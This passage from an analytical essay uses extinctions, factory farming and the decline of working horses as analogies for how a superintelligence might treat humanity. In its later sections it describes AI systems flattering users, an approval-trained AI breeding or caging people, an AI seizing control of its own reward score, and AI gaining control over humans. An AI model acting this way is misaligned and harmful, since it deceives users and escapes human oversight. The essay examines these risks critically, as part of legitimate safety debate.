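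The surviving species also appear to have declined. *Worldwide Late Pleistocene and Early Holocene population declines in extant megafauna* (2023) used the genomes of 139 living species of large mammals to estimate their past population sizes, which is possible because small populations lose genetic variety. It found declines in 91% of the species, steepest in the largest ones, and the spread of humans explained the pattern better than climate did. Svenning's group at Aarhus University in Denmark worked on all three of these analyses, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent teams would be.

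Evidence from other teams suggests that humans also caused the extinctions in Australia, though it has one large gap. Van der Kaars, Miller and colleagues (2017), in *Humans rather than climate the primary cause of Pleistocene megafaunal extinction*, studied a core of mud from the seabed off the south-west coast. It contains spores of a fungus that grows on the dung of large plant-eaters, and the number of spores drops sharply around 45,000 to 43,000 years ago, soon after people arrived. Saltré, Rodríguez-Rey and colleagues (2016), in *Climate change not to blame for late Quaternary megafauna extinctions in Australia*, also rejected climate as the cause.

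But archaeologists have found no site in Australia where people clearly killed these animals. Michael Archer and colleagues (2025) weakened the case further when they re-examined a cut leg bone of a giant kangaroo from Mammoth Cave in Western Australia. In 1980, Archer had helped present the bone as evidence of butchery. He now thinks someone made the cut long after the animal died, perhaps while collecting the bone as a fossil.

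### The moa

The strongest case is the moa, a flightless bird. Females of the largest species could weigh over 200 kg. Nine species of moa lived in New Zealand when Polynesian settlers arrived, and all were extinct within about two centuries.

In *Extinct New Zealand megafauna were not in decline before human colonization* (2014), Morten Allentoft and colleagues analysed DNA from 281 moas of four species and found no sign that the populations had been shrinking during the 4,000 years before people came. In *An extremely low-density human population exterminated New Zealand moa* (2014), Richard Holdaway and colleagues estimated that no more than about 2,000 people lived in New Zealand while the moas were dying out. They concluded that the settlers wiped out the moas of the eastern South Island in less than 150 years by hunting them and burning their habitat.

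So a small population without advanced technology could cause extinction, and as far as anyone knows, nobody decided to. A family that ate moa eggs couldn't count the moas in the next valley, and if it had left the eggs alone, another family could have taken them. People did come to understand what had happened, and a Māori saying describes something gone for good as "lost as the moa is lost".

### The case for climate in North America

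The North American extinctions happened during rapid changes in climate, so their cause is harder to identify. Meltzer (2020), in *Overkill, glacial history, and the extinction of North America's Ice Age megafauna*, gives several reasons to doubt that hunters caused the loss of 38 genera (groups of closely related species) there. Of 76 proposed Clovis-period sites where people killed these animals, only about 14 are well supported. Other species also died out at the time, and many of the survivors changed considerably, which suggests a broader cause than hunting.

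Meltzer also challenges the question Martin started from, which was why the animals survived earlier warm periods but not the latest one. The question depends on the assumptions that the earlier periods were similar to the latest and that the same kinds of animals lived unchanged through several of them. He argues that nobody has demonstrated either.

Svenning and colleagues reply that some earlier ice ages were colder and that abrupt swings in climate are at least 1.5 million years old. North America had relatives of the elephant continuously for 16 million years, though not always the same species, and lost them only after people arrived. Archaeologists shouldn't expect to find many kill sites, because bones rot and few sites of that age survive. These replies seem good enough to keep overkill plausible. They don't show that the end of the last ice age was harmless, and Meltzer is right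 that researchers would need to know much more about each species to rule out harm.

In *Climate change, not human population growth, correlates with Late Quaternary megafauna declines*, Stewart, Carleton and Groucutt (2021) tested for overkill by checking whether the animals declined as people became more numerous, as they should have if growing numbers of hunters killed them off. Nobody can count either population, so the researchers used radiocarbon dates as a stand-in. More dated bones and dung from a given century suggest more animals, and more dated hearths suggest more people. They had dates for 521 animals and 938 dates from human sites. Each radiocarbon date gives a range of possible years, so they repeated the analysis on many possible sequences of events. They used a Greenland ice core for temperature.

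Stewart and colleagues found no relationship between the number of people and the number of animals from 15,000 to 11,700 years ago. The animals became scarcer when it got colder, especially around the start of the Younger Dryas, a cold period that began abruptly about 12,900 years ago. They don't claim that humans played no part. Hunters could have split the herds into groups too small to survive, or killed off populations that the cold had already weakened.

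Pelton, Mackie and colleagues (2022), in *Accurate population proxies do not exist between 11.7 and 15 ka*, objected that the records are too poor for this kind of analysis. By their count, 114 of the 442 dates meant to track people in the main period didn't come from archaeological sites. Bones also decay, so fewer survive from earlier times. Those times were generally colder, so cold periods would seem to have had few animals even if the real numbers never changed. Pelton and colleagues put more trust in the date when the animals began their final decline, around 13,000 years ago, when signs of people become widespread.

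Stewart, Carleton and Groucutt (2022) pointed out in a published reply that they had followed the design and used the data of an earlier study, Broughton and Weitzel's *Population reconstructions for humans and megafauna suggest mixed causes* (2018). Broughton and Weitzel had looked at individual animals and regions separately. They linked three cases to hunting and found five that fitted climate change better. Pelton and colleagues' criticism also applies to part of that study. If Pelton and colleagues are right, the dates don't support either side.

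The moa extinctions also make Stewart and colleagues' result less damaging to the overkill hypothesis than it first appears. A population of 2,000 people was enough to exterminate nine species on islands with a combined area larger than Great Britain, and a population that small leaves few hearths for archaeologists to date.

More recent work has looked at what people ate. In *Mammoth featured heavily in Western Clovis diet*, James Chatters and colleagues (2024) used chemical traces in the remains of a small boy, who died in Montana about 12,800 years ago, to work out what his mother had eaten. Mammoth was the largest part of her diet. This is direct evidence that Clovis people ate mammoth regularly, but it comes from one family. In South America, Luciano Prates and colleagues (2025) found that bones of extinct large animals dominated the food remains at most of the early sites they studied.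 *Late Pleistocene South American megafaunal extinctions associated with rise of Fishtail points* (2021) had already connected the extinctions there with the spread of a new type of spearhead.

The evidence suggests that humans were the main cause of the extinctions worldwide, but it remains unclear how much the climate contributed in North America and northern Eurasia. The mix of causes probably varied from place to place. *Collapse of the mammoth-steppe in central Yukon* (2021) argues that no single factor is likely to explain the whole event, because the losses were so spread out in time.

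### Tegmark's black rhino

In *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI*, Tegmark (2023) compares the threat from superintelligence to a more recent extinction, that of the West African black rhino. He writes that humans drove the rhino extinct "not because we were rhino-haters" but because humans were smarter and had different goals for its habitats and horns. If a superintelligence drove us extinct, he thinks our extinction would most likely be "a banal side effect" that we couldn't predict, just as the rhinos couldn't predict theirs. For example, he writes, a machine might remove the oxygen from the atmosphere to keep metal from corroding.

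The West African black rhino was a subspecies. Surveyors looked for it in 2006 in Cameroon, its last refuge, and found none. The International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN), which keeps the main global list of threatened species, declared it extinct in 2011. Other subspecies of black rhino survive, with more than 6,000 animals between them. (In a 2025 interview for The World's *Nobel laureates sound the alarm over artificial superintelligence*, Tegmark speaks of the "North American black rhino". There was never such an animal, and he presumably meant the West African one.)

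A more serious problem is that poachers killed the rhino deliberately, largely for its horn, rather than as a side effect of doing something else. Buyers wanted the horn for traditional medicine and dagger handles. A poacher may have nothing against rhinos, but goes looking for one because part of its body is valuable. That makes this partly a case of exploitation, like pig farming. When horn becomes scarce, its price can rise, which gives poachers a reason to go after the last few animals. In the worked example, the hunted share would then increase as the herd got smaller.

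A superintelligence would exploit humans only if it had a use for them, but it could harm them as a side effect of using land, energy or air. Most versions of the predictive reading rely on side effects of this kind, while the rhino mainly illustrates exploitation.

Mammoths and moas have the same weakness as examples, because the people who hunted them for food intended each death, though not the extinctions.

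There are better examples of side effects. Haast's eagle, the largest eagle known, hunted moas and died out after people had eaten its prey. Svenning and colleagues mention large dung beetles, which nobody had a use for, as well as scavenging birds and a large vampire bat that all disappeared along with the megafauna they depended on. Tegmark's own essay gives another good example, an orangutan in a rainforest that people are clearing. Companies usually clear such forests for the timber or the land, and the orangutan happens to live there.

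### What the 83% measures

Tegmark also refers to "the other 83%" of wild mammals that humans have killed off. This figure is the loss of biomass, the combined weight of all the animals, rather than the share of species lost. It comes from *The biomass distribution on Earth* (Bar-On, Phillips and Milo, 2018), which estimates that wild mammals contained about 0.04 billion tonnes of carbon before the megafauna extinctions and contain about 0.007 billion tonnes now.

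The loss of species is far smaller. The IUCN lists fewer than 2% of mammal species as extinct since 1500, and even the 177 extinct large mammals counted by Sandom and colleagues are few compared with the about 6,000 mammal species alive today. Biomass can fall a long way without any extinctions, because one elephant weighs as much as a hundred thousand mice or more. Nearly half of the lost biomass was in the sea, mostly because of whaling.

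The estimate for the time before humans is also very rough. *Underrated past herbivore densities could lead to misoriented sustainability policies* traces it to a 2008 calculation and says that the media and environmental groups have largely ignored the uncertainty. If wild herds were denser than that calculation assumed, the true loss would exceed 83%.

VIVA reported that Tegmark also made a larger claim, telling the Swedish broadcaster SVT in 2023 that humans had already exterminated about half of all other species. Recorded extinctions are far fewer. The claim would be fair, and even an understatement, if limited to the largest animals, since about 101 of 150 genera of megafauna disappeared, according to *Collapse of the mammoth-steppe in central Yukon*.

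Bar-On and colleagues also found that while wild mammals declined, the total biomass of mammals rose about fourfold, to roughly 0.17 billion tonnes of carbon. Livestock now make up about 60% of that biomass, humans 36% and wild mammals 4%. The aurochs, the wild ancestor of cattle, died out in Poland in 1627, but there are now more than a billion cattle. A forecast based only on the mammoths would miss that humans have greatly increased the numbers of the few mammals they use, while most of the others have declined.

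### If climate did much of the killing

If Stewart and colleagues are right that cold rather than hunting killed most of North America's megafauna, the analogy loses its most famous example. The moa is still a clear case, and one is enough to show that a more capable species can exterminate another without planning to. But to show that this is what probably happens, we need to know how often it has happened. If humans caused nearly all the extinctions, large animals usually fared very badly when they first met humans, but if the climate caused half of them, the record is much less grim.

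Even the full record would not give a probability of human extinction. Humans weigh about as much as some of the animals that died out, and they breed slowly. But they live in every climate, eat almost anything and survived the Younger Dryas without modern technology. The animals in the record also faced hunters, and few people expect a superintelligence to hunt humans for food.

If a changing climate killed the mammoths, their extinction would in one way be closer to what Tegmark fears. A change in temperature has no goals, and it may have killed them by changing the plants they ate. If a superintelligence altered the atmosphere or covered farmland with power plants, people would similarly be in danger of dying because their surroundings no longer supported them. Unlike the climate, though, the superintelligence could in principle change its plans and prevent this.

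If both causes contributed, as Broughton and Weitzel think, the first hunters may have killed off animals that were already in decline. By the same reasoning, a superintelligence that arrived during a war or a pandemic might do more damage to people than the same system in a calmer decade.

### The pace of extinction and the pace of AI

These extinctions were slow by human standards, but later ones tended to be faster. The losses in the Americas took thousands of years, while the loss of the moas took less than two centuries. Fur hunters in the North Pacific killed Steller's sea cow, a relative of the manatee that weighed several tonnes, for its meat, and it was gone by 1768, 27 years after Europeans first described it. Between 1970 and the mid-1990s, poachers with rifles reduced Africa's black rhinos from about 65,000 to fewer than 2,500.

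Tegmark expects AI to move even faster. In 2023 he cited a prediction market that forecast less than a year between AGI and superintelligence. He also suggested that once machines do the research, the time their abilities take to double could shrink from years to weeks or hours. This forecast is contested. Even if abilities do grow that fast, the effects on the physical world could take longer. A superintelligence seeking more electricity, for example, would still need someone or something to build power stations.

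How dangerous this speed is for the weaker party depends on how quickly it can respond. Large animals in Africa had hundreds of thousands of years to adapt to human hunters, while moas had perhaps 10 or 15 generations. If AI improves gradually, humans might be more like the African animals and have time to learn what the systems do and protect themselves. But the comparison is encouraging only if adaptation saved those animals. Sandom and colleagues mention two other possible explanations: the species that were easiest to kill may have died out in Africa long before, or disease may have kept human numbers down.

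Humans also have an advantage over moas because they can notice a decline, work out the cause and change their behaviour within a few years, without waiting for evolution. But noticing a decline has not always been enough to stop it. Governments banned the international trade in rhino horn in 1977, when West African black rhinos still lived in Cameroon and Chad, and about thirty years later none were left.

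## Chickens and pigs: harm to animals that are useful

Poachers killed the last West African black rhinos for their horns, and nobody bred more rhinos to replace them. People also kill chickens and pigs for their meat, but farmers breed more every year, so neither species is in danger of dying out. Farm animals are the best evidence of what happens to a weaker species when a more capable one has a reason to keep it alive.

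### How many animals people farm

People slaughtered about 87.9 billion land animals for food in 2024, nearly 11 for every person alive, according to Faunalytics' *Global Animal Slaughter Statistics & Charts* (2026), which uses data from the UN Food and Agriculture Organization. The total rose by 1.85% in a year, while the human population grew by 0.87%. Most of the animals were chickens. Ducks came second with 4.2 billion, more than pigs, sheep and cattle combined. People slaughter more than 200 million chickens and 3.8 million pigs every day, according to Our World in Data's *How many animals get slaughtered every day?*

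The true total is higher. The FAO records fish by weight, so nobody knows how many individual fish die. Its figures also leave out the male chicks that hatcheries kill because they will never lay eggs, according to Our World in Data's *More than 80 billion land animals are slaughtered for meat every year*.

Factory farming means raising animals indoors at high density and low cost, with breeding, feed and housing chosen for output. It has no official definition, and no international body counts factory-farmed animals. *Global Farmed & Factory Farmed Animals Estimates* (Anthis and Anthis, 2019), the usual source for a global figure, estimates that 74% of farmed land animals are in factory farms. Including fish, the share is over 90% of all farmed animals.

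The method works best for the United States. Our World in Data's *How many animals are factory-farmed?* (2023) explains that the researchers used the national farm census to count the animals on farms large enough to meet the government's definition of a concentrated feeding operation. A medium-sized chicken operation, for example, has at least 37,500 birds. By this measure, 99% of US livestock were factory-farmed in 2022, and 75% of cattle were. The definition depends on the number of animals and not the space they have, so a very large farm with plenty of room would still qualify, though there are probably few of those.

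Most other countries have no comparable data. For land animals, the global estimate relies heavily on figures from the Worldwatch Institute, an environmental research group whose method Anthis and Anthis acknowledge is unclear. They treat virtually all fish farms as factory farms, and they estimate that between 39 billion and 216 billion farmed fish are alive at any time. The 74% figure is therefore rough. It is also a share of the animals alive at one moment. Chickens raised for meat live only a few weeks, so they make up a larger share of the animals killed in a year than of those alive on a given day, and the factory-farmed share of deaths is probably above 74%.

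### How cheap meat came to override welfare

According to *Broiler genetics and the future outlook* (Siegel, 2023), the chicken Americans ate a century ago was mostly a by-product of the egg industry. Farmers sold hens that had stopped laying and young males they had no use for. In 1923 Cecile Steele, who kept a few laying hens in Delaware, ordered 50 chicks and received 500 by mistake. She raised them for meat, made a good profit and ordered 1,000 the next year, and her neighbours soon copied her. Demand grew as chicken became cheaper relative to other goods. The average American ate 9.4 kg of chicken in 1950 and 39.2 kg in 2005, and between 1960 and 2004 poultry prices rose only half as fast as other consumer prices.

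To meet this demand, farmers had to move chickens indoors, but without sunlight the birds couldn't make vitamin D and developed rickets, a softening of the bones. In the 1920s researchers found that adding cod liver oil to the feed prevented this, which let farmers keep flocks indoors all year. *Locomotor Health in Modern Broiler Chickens* (Lisiecka, Kościów and Łukasiewicz Mierzejewska, 2026) still lists a lack of vitamin D3 among the causes of rickets. Crowding also spreads disease. From about 1950 farmers added antibiotics to feed, which controlled some infections and made the birds grow faster. Both discoveries helped chickens in one way, since fewer had rickets or died of infections, but they also removed the limits that had kept flocks small and outdoors.

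In 1945 the "Chicken of Tomorrow" competition began in the United States, with prizes for meatier chickens, and breeders crossed the winning lines to produce the first commercial hybrids. Early breeders had limited statistical tools, so they concentrated on traits that were easy to measure and strongly inherited, such as weight, feed use and the amount of meat. According to *Impacts of genetic selection on satellite cell function in poultry*, chickens took 10 to 12 weeks to reach market weight in the 1950s and now take five or six.

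A farmer who disliked this had little choice, because kinder farming usually costs more. *Artificial selection for improved energy efficiency is reaching its limits* compares current birds, which reach a slaughter weight of 2.2 kg in about 35 days, with slower-growing ones that would take 56 days. The slower birds would need 27% more feed energy to reach that weight. If feed makes up 60% of a farm's costs (a rough assumption), each bird would cost about 16% more to raise, not counting the cost of three more weeks in the shed. A farm with a profit margin of 5% would lose money if it sold these birds at the same price. It has to find customers who will pay more, as free-range and organic farms do, or lose business to farms that keep the fast-growing birds.

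Most customers never see the farms. In 1962 American producers sold 83% of their chickens as whole birds. By 2005 they sold 11% that way and the rest as pieces or processed products, such as nuggets, which don't show a shopper whether the bird could walk.

Pig farming followed a similar course. Many farms keep pregnant sows in gestation crates, metal stalls too narrow for the sow to turn around in. Producers say that sows in groups fight over food, and that stalls let a worker feed and check each animal separately. Both points are true, but sows can live in groups without much fighting if they have enough space and well-managed feeding, which costs more.

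The system developed without anyone needing to want the animals to suffer, which is the strongest support that farming gives to the predictive reading of the analogy. Several decisions that each made sense to the people involved, some of which helped the animals, led to a system that very few people would have chosen if someone had described it to them in 1923.

### What breeding did to the broiler

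Broilers are chickens raised for meat. Researchers in Canada have kept flocks of older types without selecting them any further, which makes it possible to measure how breeding changed broilers. At the University of Alberta, Martin Zuidhof and colleagues (2014) raised 180 chicks each of a 1957 type, a 1978 type and a commercial type from 2005. All three groups got the same modern feed in the same kind of pen.

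| Type of chicken | Average weight at 56 days | Feed per kg of weight gained, to 42 days | Feed per kg of breast meat, days 22 to 56 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | 905 g | 2.9 kg | 28.2 kg |
| 1978 | 1,808 g | 1.9 kg | 17.0 kg |
| 2005 | 4,202 g | 1.7 kg | 9.4 kg |

The 2005 birds were more than four and a half times as heavy as the 1957 birds at the same age. Because the feed and housing were the same, nearly all of the difference must come from breeding. The comparison makes the 1957 birds look slightly worse than they were, because the feed followed recommendations for the 2005 type and the 1957 birds spilled a lot of theirs, which inflates their feed figures.

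Zuidhof's team also fitted a growth curve to the weights:

W(t) = M × exp(−exp(−b(t − T)))

W(t) is a bird's weight at t days old, M is the weight at which it would stop growing, b measures how quickly it matures, and T is the age in days at which it grows fastest. For the 1957 birds, M was 2.37 kg, b was 0.0273 and T was 53.5. For the 2005 birds, M was 7.11 kg, b was 0.0403 and T was 40.4. With these values, a 2005 bird weighs just over 2 kg at 35 days, and a 1957 bird takes about four months to reach the same weight. The four-month figure is an extrapolation, since the experiment lasted 56 days, but *The Impact of Cardiovascular Health and Welfare on Meat Quality* reports a similar result from an earlier comparison, in which a 2001 type reached 1.8 kg in 32 days and a 1957 type needed more than 100.

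Bones, hearts and lungs have to support this growth. *Leg Disorders in Broiler Chickens* (Knowles, Kestin and colleagues, 2008) reports the largest survey of how well the birds walk. Specially trained vets visited 176 flocks, usually about three days before slaughter, and scored about 51,000 birds from 0 (walks normally) to 5 (can't stand). The birds were 40 days old on average, and the flocks belonged to five companies that together produced more than half of Britain's chicken.

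Only 2.2% of the birds walked completely normally. 27.6% scored 3 or worse, including 3.3% that scored 4 or 5 and could barely walk or couldn't walk at all. Knowles and colleagues use 3 as the cutoff because studies with painkillers suggest that birds with this score or worse can be in pain. In one such study, by T. C. Danbury and colleagues (2000), lame chickens chose more of a feed containing a painkiller than healthy chickens did.

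The survey probably underestimates the problem in Britain at the time, because the companies took part voluntarily, two other large ones refused, and farms had already killed some of the lamest birds. At one company, only 8.5% of birds scored 3 or worse on the first visits, compared with 23% to 30% at the other four. So even within this system, companies could do much better than most did.

Knowles and colleagues then looked for what distinguished the better flocks. Each extra hour of darkness a day was associated with a 0.079 improvement in a flock's average score, and each extra day of age with a score 0.048 worse. Birds also walked better if they ate whole wheat or if their feed pellets had crumbled. The researchers think most of these factors worked by slowing growth, because chickens eat little in the dark, digest whole wheat slowly and eat less when the pellets are broken. Most of the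 remedies would therefore reduce production. This was a survey, not an experiment, so some of these links may have other causes.

Breeders have since paid more attention to leg health. Lisiecka and colleagues cite a study in which several measures of leg health improved over 25 years of selection in commercial breeding lines, and they conclude that breeders can improve walking ability and growth together. They also find that lameness persists and has many causes besides fast growth, including infection and lack of exercise. *Welfare of broilers on farm*, a European scientific opinion from 2023, concludes that birds growing by less than 50 g a day are generally less prone to leg problems. A Danish study, *Effects of broiler strain and stocking density on causes of death*, found no significant difference in leg disorders between types of production. But it examined birds that had died on the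 farm, and most lame birds live until slaughter, so it is weak evidence of how well the survivors walked.

Faster growth has harmed the parents too. Birds kept for breeding have to live much longer than their offspring, and they would become too heavy to breed well if they ate as much as they wanted. Farmers restrict their feed, so these birds are hungry for much of their lives.

### Survival without welfare

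Chickens are probably the most numerous birds in the world, with more than 20 billion alive at any time. By the measures biologists use for a species, they are thriving. Yet a typical broiler, which could live for several years, lives for five or six weeks and may spend the last of them in pain.

Chickens can be numerous without faring well because a farmer's income depends on how much meat the flock produces. The farmer's interests partly match the chicken's. Both are better off if the bird survives until slaughter, so farmers give chickens vaccines, warmth and protection from foxes. In the survey by Knowles and colleagues, flocks that had received extra antibiotics walked better. But a bird that limps to the feeder still puts on weight. If preventing lameness in a few birds means slowing the growth of the whole flock, a farmer who looks only at profit will accept the lameness.

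This weakens Butler's argument that dependence would make machines kind to humans. His cheerful view of livestock may have been more accurate for the farms he knew, before anyone kept chickens by the tens of thousands. Humans still depend on chickens for much of their meat, but this has protected the species while doing little for individual chickens, because no single bird matters much to the supply.

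Human survival is too low a standard for judging an encounter with superintelligence. By that standard, a future would count as a success even if billions of people lived in conditions as bad for them as broiler sheds are for chickens.

### Whether concern catches up

Many people dislike factory farming once they learn about it, and some laws have changed. If concern for animals reliably led people to stop harming them eventually, farming would be evidence that a powerful species corrects its mistakes, but the record so far is mixed.

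The European Union banned the smallest, barest cages for laying hens from 2012. Many farms replaced them with "enriched" cages, which are somewhat larger and contain a perch and a nest. In October 2020 campaigners submitted a petition with about 1.4 million signatures asking the EU to end cages altogether. The European Commission promised to propose a law by the end of 2023, according to The Brussels Times' *EU’s new Livestock Strategy prioritizes competitiveness amid animal welfare concerns*, but missed that deadline. In July 2026 it said it would make proposals for hens and broilers by the end of 2026 and for pigs in 2027. Food Ingredients First's *EU Livestock Strategy revives cage-free farming push as Brussels targets protein security* reported that none of this was binding.

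A draft of the law for hens leaked in November 2026. FarmingUK's *EU egg producers could have until 2040 to abandon cages* reports that the draft would give existing farms 12 years to convert. If the law took effect in 2028, some hens could still be in cages in 2040, twenty years after the petition. About 135 million hens, 34.5% of the EU flock, were in enriched cages in 2025. The draft would also end the routine killing of male chicks, about 330 million a year, after a five-year transition. The Commission expected to present its plan on 9 December and could still change it.

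The cost seems small for such a long delay. In the draft, the Commission estimates that egg prices would rise by about 0.5% on average, though farms that still have cages to replace would presumably face much higher costs than the rest. Britain may move faster. Its government has proposed phasing out enriched cages by January 2032, but had not made a decision as of mid-November 2026.

In the United States, the main reforms came from voters. In 2018, more than 60% of California voters supported Proposition 12, which sets minimum space requirements for breeding pigs, calves raised for veal and laying hens. Two years earlier, nearly 80% of Massachusetts voters had supported a similar measure, Question 3. The New Lede's *Senate Farm Bill draft leaves out industry-backed provision* explains that both require enough room for the animals to turn around, lie down and extend their limbs. Proposition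 12 applies to covered meat and eggs sold in California wherever the animals were raised, so farms in other states can't undercut Californian farms there by using crates.

That feature made the law controversial. The Supreme Court upheld it by 5 votes to 4 in 2023. In April 2026 the House of Representatives passed a farm bill that would stop states from imposing such rules on animals raised elsewhere. By 18 September a Senate committee had advanced its own version without that provision, according to Vet Times' *Farm Bill advances without controversial act amid welfare row* (2026), but senators could still add it back. The American Veterinary Medical Association supports overriding Proposition 12, arguing that its requirements lack a scientific basis and make it harder for vets to adapt care to individual animals. SAN's *The $30M fight over pigs, pork and state power* reports that pork producers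 cite a study in which prices for the affected products rose by nearly 20% in California. Critics reply that about 27% of producers already comply and that the market has adjusted.

Many of the people who voted for these laws must have been buying meat from crated pigs before the laws passed, but they were not necessarily hypocrites. A shopper who pays more changes the lives of very few animals, while a law applies to every producer at once and removes the price advantage of the cheapest ones. Agreements between companies can have some of the same effect. Food Ingredients First reports that food companies tracked by Compassion in World Farming have moved an average of 79% of their eggs to cage-free supply. Dutch supermarkets have switched their fresh chicken to slower-growing breeds.

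But most reforms concern cages, while most broilers live loose in sheds, and a ban on cages doesn't change how fast they grow. The number of land animals killed rose by about 1.6 billion between 2023 and 2024, roughly 12 times the number of hens in cages in the EU. People became concerned about a few practices several decades late, and their concern hasn't kept pace with the growth of the industry.

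The reforms also depended on humans who cared about animals and had votes or money; the chickens played no part in winning them. Humans could tell a superintelligence what was hurting them, which would remove ignorance as an excuse for neglect, but this would help only if the system, or someone who could restrain it, cared.

### Whether a superintelligence would have a use for humans

Farming is a clear example of exploitation, but the analogy may not extend to AI. People farm chickens to eat them. A superintelligence would want electricity, materials and computer hardware, and human bodies are a poor source of all three.

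In the film *The Matrix*, machines farm people for electricity. Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, considers this highly unlikely, and basic physics supports this view. A person who eats 2,400 kilocalories a day gives off about 116 watts, mostly as heat, and all of that energy comes from the food. A machine could get more power by burning the food directly, and much more by covering the cropland with solar panels. Chicken farmers also lose energy when they turn grain into meat, but they accept the loss because people will pay more for meat. A machine that needs only electricity has no similar reason to pass the energy through people first.

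An AI might more plausibly want human labour, at least until machines can do the same work more cheaply. It might also keep some people to study, as scientists keep mice. It would probably need far fewer people for that than are alive now, and it might learn as much from records and simulations.

This objection is strong because, beyond facts about human bodies, it assumes only that a superintelligence could find better sources of energy. An AI with no use for people would have no reason to cage them, so an orangutan whose forest has been cleared would be a better comparison than a chicken.

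The reply is that an AI might have a goal that refers to humans. Such a goal could come from training, because developers already use human approval to train AI systems. In a common method, people choose the better of two answers, and a second model learns to predict their choices. Developers then adjust the main system so that its answers get higher predicted scores. They want a helpful system, but if the training produced one that wanted approval for its own sake, it would need someone to approve of it.

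Like the chicken breeders, such a system would want a great deal of one trait and might have no interest in the others. It could select or alter people so that they approved more readily, keep them wherever took the fewest resources, and neglect whatever didn't affect their approval. In their book, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI called Mink, trained to delight its users, which might come to prefer humans bred for delight and kept in cages that take few resources to run. Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering, has argued more generally that an AI with slightly wrong goals could cause more suffering than one with entirely alien goals, because the slightly wrong one is more likely to keep beings that can suffer.

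There is some evidence for the early steps. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it made the model flatter users excessively. The company said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback. Stuart Russell has argued that systems that choose what people see on social media can increase clicks by making users' tastes more predictable, though he doesn't think the systems intend this. This effect is hard to measure outside simulations, and researchers disagree about its size.

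No direct evidence supports the later steps. A flattering chatbot shows that training on approval can produce behaviour that is less honest but wins more approval. It doesn't show that the chatbot has approval as a lasting goal, much less that a superintelligence would rearrange human lives to get more of it. The superintelligence might instead have the goal of raising the score that records approval, in which case it could seize control of the score and ignore people altogether.

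Even an AI that wanted approval for its own sake might not need humans to provide it. It could build simple programs that expressed approval and used far fewer resources than a person. Whether it would accept them depends on details of its goal that nobody can predict. People who love chicken usually won't accept a picture of it, but many will accept a good imitation made from plants. Yudkowsky and Soares also consider a version of Mink that prefers artificial conversation partners and so has no reason to keep humans.

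For humans to end up like chickens, an AI would need to gain control and have a lasting goal that involved humans but missed most of what they care about. Real humans would also have to serve that goal better than any substitute. Nobody has a sound way to estimate the chance of this outcome, but it seems much less likely than harm from indifference, which requires only that the AI seek resources that people also need. Still, the result could be worse than extinction, so a low probability isn't enough reason to dismiss it.

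It is also unclear how badly such people would fare. Broilers suffer partly because breeders selected for weight, which has little to do with how a chicken feels. Approval is more closely tied to contentment, so people altered to approve of everything might feel quite happy. But an AI that altered people to say they approved could produce the words without the feeling, just as early breeders, who selected for what they could easily measure, got heavier chickens with weaker legs.

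## Horses and ants: usefulness and the ability to bargain

Farmers keep breeding chickens because nothing else produces chicken meat as cheaply. Horses were once similarly hard to replace. In 1900 they ploughed fields and hauled goods through cities in the United States, and no machine could do all of that for the price of their feed. Then engines improved, and most of the horses were gone within about 60 years.

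### What happened to working horses

Earlier inventions had been good for horses. Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee point out, in an essay excerpted in Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, that the number of horses and mules in the United States grew sixfold between 1840 and 1900, to more than 21 million, even though railways were replacing stagecoaches. *Learning (more) from horse employment history* reports that horses remained central to the English and then the American economy for 600 years, and that people repeatedly made wrong predictions that technology would replace them.

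The number of horses and mules in the United States reached about 26.5 million in 1915 and fell 88%, to 3.1 million, by 1960 (Kilby 2007, *The Demographics of the U.S. Equine Population*). *Reshaping the Landscape* (Olmstead and Rhode 2001) puts the peak on farms slightly later, at 26.7 million in 1918, and also estimates how much of the pulling power on farms came from tractors.

| Year | Horses and mules (Kilby) | Tractors' share of farm pulling power (Olmstead and Rhode) |
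|---|---|---|
| 1920 | 25.2 million | 11% |
| 1930 | 18.9 million | 40% |
| 1940 | 13.9 million | 65% |
| 1950 | 7.6 million | 88% |
| 1960 | 3.1 million | 97% |

The decline sped up, from about a quarter of the population in the 1920s to well over half in the 1950s. Early tractors were huge and could plough but couldn't weed between rows of growing corn, so many farmers kept horses for the jobs that tractors did badly. In 1940 most farms with a tractor still had horses or mules. Then manufacturers made tractors smaller and more versatile, which left fewer jobs for the animals. By 1956, about two-thirds of the farms that still worked their horses or mules did so on fewer than ten days a year (Csorba 1959, *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms*).

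Horses also lost the land that fed them. Each year, a farm horse ate the crops from about three acres. In 1915 American horses and mules ate the crops from 93 million acres, and by 1960 they needed only 5 million. Farmers used the freed cropland to grow food and fibre for people, and put cattle on most of the horses' pasture.

From 1920 to 1940 the number of horses and mules on farms fell by a little under 3% a year, which farmers could have achieved largely by breeding fewer foals. From 1950 to 1958 it fell by about 10% a year, and slaughter played a larger part. In 1952, the peak year, federally inspected plants killed more than 357,000 horses and mules for animal food, mostly for dogs and cats. Csorba calculates that this kind of slaughter accounted for about 40% of the animals that disappeared from farms between 1948 and 1958. His method probably overstates the share, because he counts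 only the net fall in numbers and leaves out the animals that foals replaced.

### Leontief's comparison

In *The Long-Term Impact of Technology on Employment and Unemployment* (1983), the Nobel-winning economist Wassily Leontief predicted that humans would become less important to production, just as horses had become less important to farming until tractors replaced them. *Jobs threatened by machines* (2016) points out that cutting the horses' oat rations might have delayed the switch to tractors but wouldn't have stopped it. The equivalent for a human worker would be accepting lower pay.

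Leontief also joked that if horses had been able to vote, they might have persuaded Congress to pay for their upkeep. Congress did later spend money on horses, after people lobbied for it. Kilby reports that the federal programme for wild horses and burros had a budget of $39.6 million in 2005. Humans can vote and own property, and both protect them even if nobody wants their labour, as long as governments and courts still have power over whoever, or whatever, does the work.

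Most economists have rejected Leontief's comparison. Albrecht, in *You are not a horse*, argues that horses basically had one job, whereas people do many. He writes that demand for human labour would fall to zero only if no dollar anyone spent paid for human work at any stage, including design, delivery and cleaning the factory. That seems unlikely while people have money, since some will want a human priest or a human football team.

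Demand for horses didn't fall to zero. About a third of American farms still used horses or mules for at least one day's work in 1956, but there wasn't enough work to justify feeding 26 million of them. Demand for a worker's labor has to cover the cost of living, which is a much higher bar than being above zero.

### "But we still have horses"

Some people find the horse story reassuring because horses still exist. Yudkowsky and Soares reply on their book's website, in *But we still have horses. Why wouldn’t AI keep us around?*, that an equivalent fall in the human population would be the worst thing that had ever happened. A loss of 88% would leave fewer than a billion of the about 8.2 billion people alive.

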